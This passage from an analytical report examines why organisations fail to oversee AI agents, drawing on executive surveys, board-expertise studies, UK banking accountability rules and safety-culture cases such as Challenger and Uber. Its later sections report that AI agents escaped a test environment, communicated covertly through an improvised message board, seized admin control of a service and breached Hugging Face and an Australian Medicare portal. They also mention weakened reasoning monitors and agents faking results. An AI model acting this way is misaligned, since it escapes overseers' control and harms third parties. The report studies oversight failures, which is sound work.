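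Random assignment makes it likely that the consultations caused these shifts. The result on accuracy is much less certain, because everyone was forecasting the same share over the same month. If Nvidia's price had risen enough, the more optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate. Executives may have copied some of the decimals in their forecasts from ChatGPT's answer. Çelebi reports five explanations for the result, including that ChatGPT extended the past rise into the future and that executives deferred to its detailed answers, but the experiment did not test them separately.

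Independent evidence gives some support to the first explanation. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026) summarises a talk by the finance professor Clifton Green, whose research found that language models rank shares largely by extrapolating from past returns, and that careful prompting reduces this only modestly. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns* (2024), GPT-4's forecasts of a share's return over the next month averaged 2.2%, which would compound to about 30% a year.

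Executives are hardly a reliable alternative. In an earlier survey cited by the same paper, finance chiefs gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the market's return, but the return fell inside them only 36% of the time. GPT-4 was much less overconfident. The peer group in the Nvidia experiment may therefore have benefited mainly from having somebody to disagree with.

This evidence concerns older models, and forecasting a share price is very different from deciding what an agent may do. It still suggests that consulting a fluent source can make leaders more confident without making them better informed. Many leaders already seem confident. ITWeb's *Veeam research highlights disconnect between AI confidence and reality* describes a survey of 300 senior US leaders, 80% of whom were confident that they could scale AI safely. Nearly half acknowledged that their confidence was based more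 on intuition than on evidence they could show an outsider.

### What leaders do after an incident

Leaders who lack understanding of AI should learn a good deal from an incident. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* reports a survey of 3,221 executives in September 2026, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In the survey, 80% said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. Of those, only 40% cited a change to AI governance policy or frameworks in response. Nearly half of the whole sample therefore had an incident reach the top but reported no such change.

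Leaders at those organisations must have known that something had gone wrong, so unawareness cannot explain why the policy stayed the same. But Market Business News notes that an organisation may have responded with training, software changes or existing controls instead. The oven-maker, for example, could remove the agent's access to bank details in an afternoon without changing its policy. The survey's definition of an incident was also broad, ranging from a bad decision driven by AI to a security breach, and some incidents would not justify a new policy.

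Leaders might also not understand a failure even after they hear about it. The oven-maker's directors might hear that the agent had paid the wrong account but never learn that it was using a clerk's login, which gave it permission to make the payment. The 40% figure is therefore evidence against the idea that leaders would act if they heard about failures, but much weaker evidence about whether they would act if they understood them.

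Answers to another question point more clearly to incentives. When organisations want to deploy AI faster than their governance is ready for, 56% continue within agreed risk limits while governance catches up, and 33% wait. The question was specifically about cases where governance isn't ready, so those who continue know that it isn't. Continuing may still be sensible if the limits are good, and people who worry about excess caution would probably approve. But only 37% of all respondents had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in AI governance, so many of those limits may be based on somebody's impression.

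Leaders report reasons to hurry. In Veeam's global survey, 83% of chief executives felt pressure to accelerate their AI and data capabilities. According to CIO Dive, 61% of executives in a survey by Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, feared losing their job if they failed to lead their organisation through the AI transition. In the BCG survey, chief executives believed that 35% of their performance evaluation depended on meeting targets for returns on AI, whereas directors put it at 27%. Chief executives may therefore be responding to more pressure than their boards think they are applying.

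Pressure to act can also be the reason leaders lack understanding. IT-Online's *There are hurdles, but CEOs are serious about AI* (2025) reports on an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% of whom said that the risk of falling behind drives investment in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. Only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow". Many of them seem to have been investing before they understood the value, while believing that they should take their time.

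The clearest example of knowing without acting comes from another Veeam survey, reported in *Data visibility gap grows as AI deployments surge ahead* (Davison, 2026). In the survey, 99% of decision-makers agreed that data sovereignty, meaning control over where data is held and whose laws apply to it, was critical, but 72.5% said their organisations were giving it lower priority than faster AI. However, it is easy to agree that something is critical, and a respondent may sincerely believe that two things are critical and that one can wait.

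Companies also seem to invest in oversight in response to outside pressure. In IBM's September survey, 41% of EU executives were accelerating investment in governance ahead of the EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, which begin in December 2027. UK executives most often cited sector regulators' expectations as their reason for investing. Executives can learn about a risk from a law as well as fear its penalties, but the deadline explains why they are spending the money this year rather than next.

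### Technical expertise on the board

If ignorance is an important cause, firms whose leaders understand technology should suffer less harm from it. AI agents are too new for there to be much evidence about them, but for more than a decade researchers have studied how the backgrounds of directors and executives relate to data breaches. Technical expertise is different from top management support, which studies of earlier technology projects often measure, because a chief executive can support a project without understanding it.

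For *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) interviewed 20 directors, 11 cybersecurity executives and 7 consultants about how boards oversee cybersecurity. Directors without expertise often tried hard, but their oversight was mostly symbolic, even when they carried out the same activities as expert directors. The paper reports that they did not see this themselves, though their expert colleagues were keenly aware of it.

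A director quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise* describes briefings where everyone nods and thanks the security chief but nothing has been communicated, because the board doesn't speak the security chief's language. A consultant adds that directors show real understanding in their second, third and fourth questions rather than their first. At the oven-maker, the first question might be whether the agent is secure. An expert director would then ask whose login it uses, and after that what else the login gives access to.

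This gives the ignorance explanation a plausible mechanism. It also suggests that a short briefing may not be enough, because a director can attend one and still not know what to ask. But interviews cannot show whether boards with experts prevent more harm.

In *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) examined breaches reported between 2005 and 2014. Firms whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year than firms without one, but relatively young committees accounted for this pattern. As a committee became more established, its firm became less likely to suffer a breach.

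A technology committee is unlikely to cause breaches, but it may help a firm notice them. A breach appears in the data only if someone notices it and the firm discloses it. Suppose one firm notices three of its ten breaches and another notices five of its six. If both disclose every breach they notice, the second firm looks worse even though it had fewer breaches. Preliminary results in *Identifying Data Breaches Timely* (Xu, Liu and Li, 2023) fit this explanation. Among public firms that suffered breaches between 2010 and 2021, those with technology committees identified them more quickly.

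The same problem will affect any comparison of firms by their AI incidents. In IBM's survey of technology executives, organisations had an average of 54 incidents with AI agents in a year, counting any unintended or harmful occurrence that a person had to correct. A firm that reports none may have very reliable agents, or it may have nobody checking their work. If the oven-maker's directors start asking about the agent's mistakes, the number of incidents in their monthly report will probably rise, but that would not by itself mean that asking was a mistake.

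Another explanation for the committees is that firms set them up after a breach. Frank's doctoral dissertation, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, used 70,606 annual observations of firms from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 confirmed breaches. Most measures of board expertise were associated with more breaches, and Frank suggests that firms often add expertise in reaction to an incident. When she controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, cybersecurity committees were associated with fewer breaches.

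The American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* summarises a study that also found that firms with past breaches were more likely to write IT oversight into their audit committee's charter. A new committee may uncover breaches that nobody noticed before, or the firm may have created it because it was already under attack. Either could explain what Higgs and colleagues found about young committees, so a high count of reported breaches is poor evidence that expertise does harm.

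Studies of executives have produced contradictory results. *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2017) looked at large American companies from 2005 to 2013. It counted executives as IT experts if they had a degree in a field such as computer science or had previously worked in IT. Companies reported more breaches when their chief executive was an IT expert and fewer when their chief financial officer was.

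They interpreted the first result as better detection and the second as better prevention. They had predicted both and gave reasons, including that finance chiefs work closer to the controls. Still, the theory is hard to disprove if either a rise or a fall in breaches can be attributed to expertise. The numbers were also small. Of the 127 reported breaches in the sample, about 12 occurred under a chief executive with IT expertise and about 4 under a finance chief with it.

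*The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, which used data to 2017, found the opposite result for chief executives. Companies whose chief executive had IT expertise had fewer breaches, as did those with a chief information officer in the top management team. The longer period or the different methods may explain the change, but the conflict is a reason to be careful with both papers.

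*Information Technology Innovativeness and Data-Breach Risk* examines the situation closest to that of a firm adopting AI agents. Using breaches from 2013 to 2021, it found that firms that were more innovative in IT had a higher risk of a breach, but that this association was weaker where managers had IT expertise. This is consistent with understanding mattering most when a technology is new and nobody has yet learned its faults by experience. However, firms that hire technically trained managers may also spend more on security, which could explain some of the benefit.

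This research gives the ignorance explanation moderate support. Expertise probably helps once it is established, which takes years. But none of the studies observed what leaders permitted. Expert directors may have asked for narrower access, or they may have worked at companies that were already careful.

### Making a named person answer

If leaders mainly lack reasons to act, making them personally answerable should change what they do. Most organisations have begun to do this, at least on paper. In IBM's September survey, 98% of executives said that their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when asked who was responsible for bad outcomes from AI agents, only 17% named the chief information or technology officer, which was the most common answer. Boards seem to have accepted responsibility for AI risk in general, but it still seems unclear who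 is answerable when an agent makes a particular mistake.

Techzine's *Gap between AI adoption and governance* reports from the Veeam survey that organisations were 24% more likely to detect odd behaviour by AI when the security chief had ultimate responsibility for the risk from agents, and 47% less likely when responsibility was shared. Help Net Security describes the same finding as a difference in confidence about spotting a misbehaving agent. This more modest claim is probably the right one, since the survey collected executives' opinions and did not test their detection. Security chiefs with ultimate responsibility may be better at finding faults, or they may just be more reluctant to admit that they can't find them.

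Personal accountability has had a longer trial in British banking. In 2013, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that top bankers had avoided accountability for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which applied to banks from March 2016, to insurers from December 2018 and to most other financial firms from December 2019.

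Under the regime, a regulator must approve senior managers before they take up their posts, and each has a written statement of his or her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager, but it must prove that the manager did not take the steps that someone in the position could reasonably be expected to take. The law Parliament passed in 2013 required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament removed that requirement in 2016. Separate rules require firms to certify each year that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs.

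The duty covers technology. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform in 2018, many lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its main IT supplier properly. In particular, it found that he had not done enough to test the supplier's assurances that it was ready.

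Accountability may work partly by making leaders better informed. Under such a duty, "nobody told me" is a weak defence if a reasonable manager would have asked. If the oven-maker were a bank, its operations director would have a personal reason to find out what the clerk's login gave access to.

It is harder to establish whether the regime makes firms safer. The Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, reviewed the regime in banks in 2019 and found that senior managers were generally clear about what they were accountable for, but that firms often could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the great majority of firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour.

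A bank has an obvious reason to say this to its regulator. The banks all entered the regime on the same day, so the evaluators had no similar banks outside it to compare them with. Other reforms after the financial crisis, such as new rules on bonuses, were also changing behaviour at the time. The evaluations therefore give fairly good evidence that managers know what they are responsible for and take it seriously, but they could not show how many failures the regime prevented.

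People can also be held accountable for failures they cannot prevent. In IBM's survey of technology executives, two-thirds said they were held accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Penalising such a person might lead her to write more memos recording that she had raised concerns, without changing the agent's permissions. The British rules partly guard against this because managers are judged on what steps were reasonable for someone in their position. An ordinary company that names an "AI owner" can easily make that person take the blame for failures without giving them the power to delay a launch.

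### How to tell ignorance from haste

The two causes should lead to different mistakes. Leaders who simply don't understand agents will probably set some limits too wide and others needlessly tight. Leaders under pressure to show returns will probably err mostly by setting limits too wide, especially near the end of a quarter. An auditor could look for these patterns by comparing each agent's permissions with what its work requires, and checking when the firm granted them. For instance, the purchasing agent has never needed to change a supplier's bank details, so its permission to do so would stand out.

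A firm could also see what leaders do with information that takes almost no effort to read. Suppose it attached a one-page list of each new agent's permissions to the approval form. If executives approved agents without opening the list, they might be avoiding it because what they learned could delay a project they had promised to finish.

An experiment could separate the causes more cleanly. A large company with many divisions could randomly choose half of them to receive a plain account of how agents fail. In a separate random draw, it could choose half whose managers' bonuses would reflect losses from agents as well as savings. This would produce four groups, which would receive the account, the new bonuses, both or neither. If divisions that received the account narrowed their agents' permissions only when they also had the new bonuses, understanding alone was not enough. The company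 would also have to count the useful work that narrower permissions prevented, since it could avoid losses from agents by not letting them do anything.

The British regime started at different times for different firms, which allows a rougher test without an experiment. Researchers could compare technology failures during 2019 at insurers, where senior managers were already personally answerable under the regime, with those at other financial firms, where most were not. As in the research on technology committees, recorded failures could mislead, because managers who fear a penalty may look harder for failures or report them more readily. A count of failures that customers can see, such as hours when they cannot reach their accounts, would depend less on what the firm chose to notice.

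## Does culture decide how warnings are treated?

Suppose a clerk at an oven manufacturer notices during the busy season that the company's AI purchasing agent has ordered the wrong fan for the third time this month. She could suspend the agent, email the project team, or return the fan and keep approving orders. If she sends the email, the outcome depends on whether the person who reads it has the authority and a reason to act. Even a director who understands AI agents well can't respond to an error that nobody reports.

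Accident investigators often cite an organisation's safety culture to explain how it handled a warning. The term is useful but imprecise, partly because investigators tend to apply it after a fatal accident.

### Culture and climate

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel advising the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. The group's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make nuclear safety an overriding priority and give it the attention its significance warrants. A conscientious operator is therefore not enough if his managers care mainly about output.

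The group later changed its mind about whose safety culture had been poor at Chernobyl. In 1986 it relied on Soviet accounts and mostly blamed the operators for breaking rules. Its revised report of 1992 gave much more weight to the reactor's design, and found a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet bodies that designed, ran and regulated nuclear plants. As examples of pressure from above, Kroll and colleagues report that the Politburo wanted plants built faster, and that on the night of the accident the operators started a safety test many hours late because nearby factories needed the power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas.

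Safety climate is narrower than culture and easier to measure. It is what staff say in surveys about the priority of safety. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced this approach in 1980 with a study of 20 Israeli factories. In a climate survey, staff at the oven-maker might say whether the operations director acts quickly when someone reports a fault in the agent. The culture includes whatever makes her act quickly, or stop doing so when parts are late.

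What staff say about checking can differ from what the firm does. If everyone is used to the clerk reading only twenty orders in a batch of sixty, staff may sincerely report that the firm takes checking very seriously. A survey can reveal that people are afraid to speak up, but it is much less likely to reveal a danger they have all stopped noticing.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Vaughan developed the idea of normalised deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which traces several years of decisions about the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers expected that the gas would never damage the rings, but engineers found damage after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981.

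Vaughan found that the engineers and managers responded to such damage with the same sequence of steps again and again:

1. Inspection after a flight turned up a sign of danger.
2. Engineers formally acknowledged that the risk was higher than they had thought.
3. They ran tests and analysed the evidence.
4. They concluded that the risk was acceptable, for example because a second ring sat behind the damaged one.
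5. The shuttle flew again and came back.

Engineers judged each shuttle flight by what they had accepted after the previous one. The design did not allow for any erosion of the O-rings, but by 1985 engineers expected some and had calculated how much the rings could take. Nobody had to break a rule for this to happen, because engineers accepted the erosion through the required reviews.

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued in a teleconference against launching *Challenger* the next morning because the forecast was below freezing. The coldest launch so far had been at about 12°C, and on that flight hot gas had leaked past the first of the two rings sealing a booster joint. The engineers recommended not launching below that temperature. But gas had also leaked on a flight at about 24°C, so their evidence that cold caused the leaks was incomplete, and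 NASA managers challenged it. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

All four mechanisms that Barkett and colleagues list contributed to the decision to launch *Challenger*. The launch had already slipped several times, and under that production pressure the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe, with inconclusive data. The safe return of 24 earlier flights gave false assurance. Structural secrecy kept the argument from senior officials. The presidential commission found that those who made the final decision to launch did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against it. Independent oversight had also weakened. NASA's safety engineers reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch, and the commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. *Challenger* broke apart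 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

Vaughan rejected the "amoral calculator" account of the Challenger launch, in which managers knowingly took a forbidden risk. People doing that would probably hide it, but these managers had followed NASA's procedures and left a long written record of why they thought the joint was safe. The commission was more critical of Thiokol's managers, and concluded that they had reversed their position against their engineers' advice "to accommodate a major customer". The two accounts are partly compatible, because a manager who wants to please a customer will find it much easier to overrule an engineer if five years of reviews have led him to think some damage is normal.

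The choice of remedy depends on what the manager believes. The threat of a personal penalty, as in British banking, may deter a manager who knows the launch is risky, but it gives one who sincerely believes the launch is safe little reason to stop it. A duty to take reasonable steps might still make him ask who disagrees.

*Challenger* is one case, and Vaughan chose it because it ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found normalised deviance in every sector. NASA was therefore probably not unusual in this respect.

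### One operator in the Uber test car

A case from 2018 is closer to the oven-maker's situation, because the firm had delegated a task to software and was paying an employee to watch it. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The operator, who was supposed to take over if the system made a mistake, had been watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

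The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It then listed three contributing failures by Uber's self-driving division, and attributed all of them to an "inadequate safety culture":

- The division's procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate. It had no dedicated safety manager. In the autumn of 2017 it had also gone from two operators in each car to one, which removed a layer of protection. A colleague in the next seat would very likely have noticed the television programme.
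- It supervised its operators poorly. Uber banned phones at the wheel and had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The company had a rule and the means of enforcing it, and had not made a habit of using them.
- It had no adequate answer to complacency, the loss of attention that experiments have repeatedly found in people who watch reliable automation. Putting one person in a car that usually drives well, at night, on a route she has driven many times, makes such lapses likely.

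*How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (The Information, 2018) reports that a manager in the test programme emailed a warning to executives and lawyers only days before the crash. He wrote that the cars were routinely having accidents and that some operators were not properly trained. That left very little time to reform the programme, but enough to take the cars off the road.

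After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and began monitoring operators in real time. Arizona prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company and later charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023. Kroll and colleagues give her as an example of a "moral crumple zone". She bears some responsibility because she chose to watch television, but her employer had set up the job so that nobody would notice.

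It is less clear what the word "culture" adds to the board's three findings. If the evidence for a poor culture is that supervisors didn't watch the recordings, the poor culture can't also explain why they didn't. The diagnosis is more informative if it predicts something else, such as a slow response to a manager's email. The Information's report fits that prediction, but investigators did not similarly investigate test programmes that had killed nobody. Some of those may also have had unwatched recordings and unanswered emails.

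### Surveys, injuries and a trial with supervisors

Studies of ordinary workplace injuries can avoid some of this hindsight, because researchers can survey workers before knowing who will get hurt. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of earlier studies. A group's shared safety climate had a stronger association with accidents and injuries than any other factor examined. Workers' safety knowledge and motivation were more closely related than safety climate to how safely they behaved.

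This evidence for culture is weaker if the injuries came first. A worker who has just seen a colleague lose a finger will probably give the company a lower score for safety. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Beus, Payne and colleagues separated studies that measured climate before the injuries from those that measured it afterwards. Injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted injuries. Climate still predicted injuries to some extent, but less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. Of the aspects of climate measured in surveys, workers' perception of management's commitment to safety was the most robust predictor.

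A firm could easily make a similar mistake with its agents. Suppose staff in one division say that managers ignore warnings about AI, and that division has had the most incidents. The managers may have caused the incidents by ignoring warnings, or the incidents may have made the staff bitter about managers who are no worse than those in other divisions.

An intervention can help separate cause from effect. In one reported in *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (Zohar, 2002), researchers repeatedly interviewed workers about recent conversations with their supervisors. Each week they told the supervisors how often safety had come up, compared with topics such as speed and schedules. The supervisors' own managers saw the same figures and used them to make clear that safety was a priority. Supervisors who received this feedback began to talk about safety more often, while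 those in the comparison groups did not. Minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and climate scores improved. These changes lasted after the intervention ended.

This is the most encouraging evidence in the field for anyone who wants to change a culture, and the method was fairly modest. The supervisors learned what they had been asking about and knew that their managers had seen it too, and nobody gave a speech about values. The oven-maker could try something similar by asking the clerk each week whether her supervisor had mentioned the agent's mistakes or only the late parts.

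But the results may not carry over to rare and serious failures. A wrong payment looks like any other payment, so it is harder for a supervisor to spot than a missing earplug. Low injury rates can also mislead. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had taken its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. The oven-maker might similarly assume that an agent's access to suppliers' bank details is safe because the agent rarely orders the wrong gasket, though the ordering record is not evidence of that.

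### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face breach

Companies that develop AI often give their newest agents to their own staff first. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe in unusual detail the warnings that preceded the break-in.

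| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in a hacking evaluation, which were using an internal service as a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the evaluation |
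| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of that service | They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they knew about; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach, which had taken place mainly between 11 and 13 July | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data |
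| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to the agents, and then to stolen Hugging Face credentials | They began stopping the evaluation within six hours of the alert and told Hugging Face the next day |
| 21 July | OpenAI had connected its agents to the breach | It announced its involvement publicly |

Structural secrecy fits this record closely. By 27 June, people in at least two parts of OpenAI had seen agents communicating in ways nobody had authorised. Yet OpenAI writes that when the outage happened a week later, neither the message board's existence nor its significance was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Those leaders treated the problem as a compromised service. They fixed the service, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate.

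There is less evidence of production pressure. OpenAI has not explained why on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June. They may have been worried about the schedule, or had no rule requiring them to stop it. They may have thought that agents in a hacking test were bound to do some hacking. If so, this would be a clear case of normalised deviance, because the test itself made the warning sign look normal. Letting the test continue might also have been a sensible decision given what they could see that day.

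Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI puts it more mildly, conceding that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". Hindsight does make the message board stand out from whatever else the staff were dealing with that week. But the importance of the 27 June alert was clear without hindsight, because the responders had already traced it to the right evaluation.

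Besides making several technical changes, OpenAI is changing how it makes decisions. It is defining which kinds of behaviour by agents staff must escalate, how severe each is, which teams must take part in the response, and who may pause or end the activity. It is also building a system that would end an evaluation if the staff it pages do not respond quickly. Kroll and colleagues recommend making commitments of this sort in advance. OpenAI's need to write them suggests that, in June, the decision to continue rested largely on the judgement of whoever was on call.

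The company also expects a lot from software that monitors the reasoning its agents write down as they work. It estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI made this estimate after using its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitoring, so it probably overstates how well the monitor would catch the next incident. Fortune (2026) also reports that, in OpenAI's evaluations of its newer model Astra, the written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. Even an early page would have been only another warning, and when the monitoring tool worked on 27 June, the people who responded to it decided to carry on.

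### Who investigated OpenAI

Outside researchers examined the agents much more closely than they examined the company. OpenAI brought in METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to understand what the agents had done. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

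However, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers most of the attack but leaves out the team that saw the message board in May, the decision of 27 June and the response to the outage. The public account of how people at OpenAI treated those warnings therefore comes from OpenAI.

The transportation board was in a much stronger position with Uber. It is independent of both the industry and its regulator, so it could report without Uber's consent that supervisors hadn't watched the recordings. Barkett and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. It has also documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.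 METR wants investigators to be able to run the models and analyse the training data. To judge a company's culture, they would also need to interview the people on call.

### Why Australia heard so late

In its review after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found an earlier incident. On 18 June, an agent it had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public data. It found no personal health records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

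OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, they emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email and three months after the breach itself.

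ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

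The incident illustrates how culture can affect the way a warning is treated without anyone suppressing it. A security engineer may see an intrusion into a portal of mostly public statistics as one more weakness to report through the usual inbox, while a government sees that a foreign company's AI has broken into a public health system. The way people at OpenAI classified the incident determined who they thought should know, so word of it reached the wrong people late.

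Services Australia behaved similarly. When a minister's adviser asked on 19 September whether the agency had involved the country's AI Safety Institute, its head of information security replied that it had not, because it had first concentrated on verification and repair. Both organisations wanted to be sure of the facts before they troubled anyone senior. This is reasonable, because it protects busy people from false alarms, but it also means that the most uncertain warnings take the longest to reach them.

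OpenAI was much quicker to tell Hugging Face, doing so on the day it found evidence of its agents' involvement. But Hugging Face had already announced a breach and was investigating it, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Australian breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. The difference could mean that OpenAI was frank mainly when someone else was likely to find out, although it did eventually report the Australian breach, which it could probably have kept quiet. The difference could also reflect the workload, as the August review covered billions of agent runs and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents.

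Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now notifies affected organisations immediately, even if it has only partial information. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. When it discovered another intrusion, into a New South Wales government system, it alerted the state within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 29 days, but it came after the prime minister had publicly rebuked the company and while parliament was paying attention. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, which would set clear expectations. A legal deadline would also apply when the company was not under such scrutiny.

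### Why a firm can't install a culture

A culture programme is a less obvious remedy than these cases suggest, because norms grow out of an organisation's history and distribution of power. For this reason, Kroll and colleagues insist that culture is "not an operating system", though they think some training helps, particularly when it teaches teams to overcome rigid hierarchy. In their account, a good culture makes it legitimate for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one. The junior pilot's decision will hold only if the airline has already accepted that it will sometimes lose money to avoid a crash.

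Thiokol's engineers objected clearly to the right managers and were overruled. Uber's manager wrote to executives. OpenAI's responders investigated their alert and discussed whether to stop. None of these people seems to have been too frightened to raise a concern, so a campaign encouraging staff to speak up would not have addressed the main problem, which was the lack of a prior agreement that a certain kind of warning would halt the work unless someone with no stake in the schedule decided otherwise.

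To give an objection that kind of standing, Barkett and colleagues suggest that staff document it formally, that managers be required to answer in writing, and that someone outside the chain of command under pressure review it. At the oven-maker, if the agent were suspended after a third wrong order, the finance director, who hasn't promised anyone savings from the agent, would decide when to restart it.

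Such rules have a drawback that accounts of disasters tend to leave out. Most warnings come to nothing, and stopping for each one disrupts work. Barkett and colleagues describe how operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant got used to handling small anomalies informally, because they could not keep the plant running if they treated each one as a possible crisis. This habit contributed to the 1979 accident, but the difficulty was real. If a firm halts its agent for every odd order, managers will soon find a way around the rule.

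A firm can reduce hindsight bias by studying all its warnings instead of only those that preceded an accident. Suppose OpenAI's on-call staff had seen 200 alerts like the one on 27 June and let the work continue each time, and 199 had proved harmless. Their decision would look much more defensible, although one breach of another company in 200 alerts might still be too many. If they had seen only three such alerts, it would look careless. OpenAI has not published such a figure, so outsiders can't easily tell a poor culture from bad luck.

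The oven-maker could also test its culture before anything goes wrong. Its auditor could plant a plausible fault in the agent's orders during a quiet month and another in the last week of a quarter. Each time, the auditor would record who noticed, whom they told and how long it took for someone with the authority to stop the agent to make a decision. If that took a day in the quiet month and three weeks at the end of the quarter, the directors would have evidence that warnings are handled more slowly at quarter-end, which a survey of attitudes probably wouldn't have shown.

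## Does training make staff able to oversee agents?

If the oven-maker's auditor plants a fault in the agent's orders and the clerk approves it, the operations director may well send the clerk on a course. Courses are easy to arrange, and EU law will require deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training. But whether a course helps depends on why the clerk missed the fault. She may not have known that 4,000 fans was an absurd number, or she may have known what a normal order looks like but stopped reading by the fifty-first order of the afternoon.

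### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does, or at least undo or limit the effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
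- Self-control: she can keep her attention on the job and carry out what she decides.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

These conditions draw on philosophical accounts of moral responsibility rather than on experiments. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for what happens, and that she is an effective overseer if she also has the right intentions. The conditions can be used to test for the "moral crumple zone" that Kroll and colleagues describe. If the clerk lacked the power or the information to stop a bad order, she was not responsible for it, even if the firm blames her.

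Sterz and colleagues think that training could help with all four conditions, but some depend much more on the firm than on the person. A course can teach the clerk how to suspend the agent, but it can't give her permission to. They warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. If the project team restarts the agent every time the clerk suspends it, her control is a pseudo-option, however well she has learned to use it.

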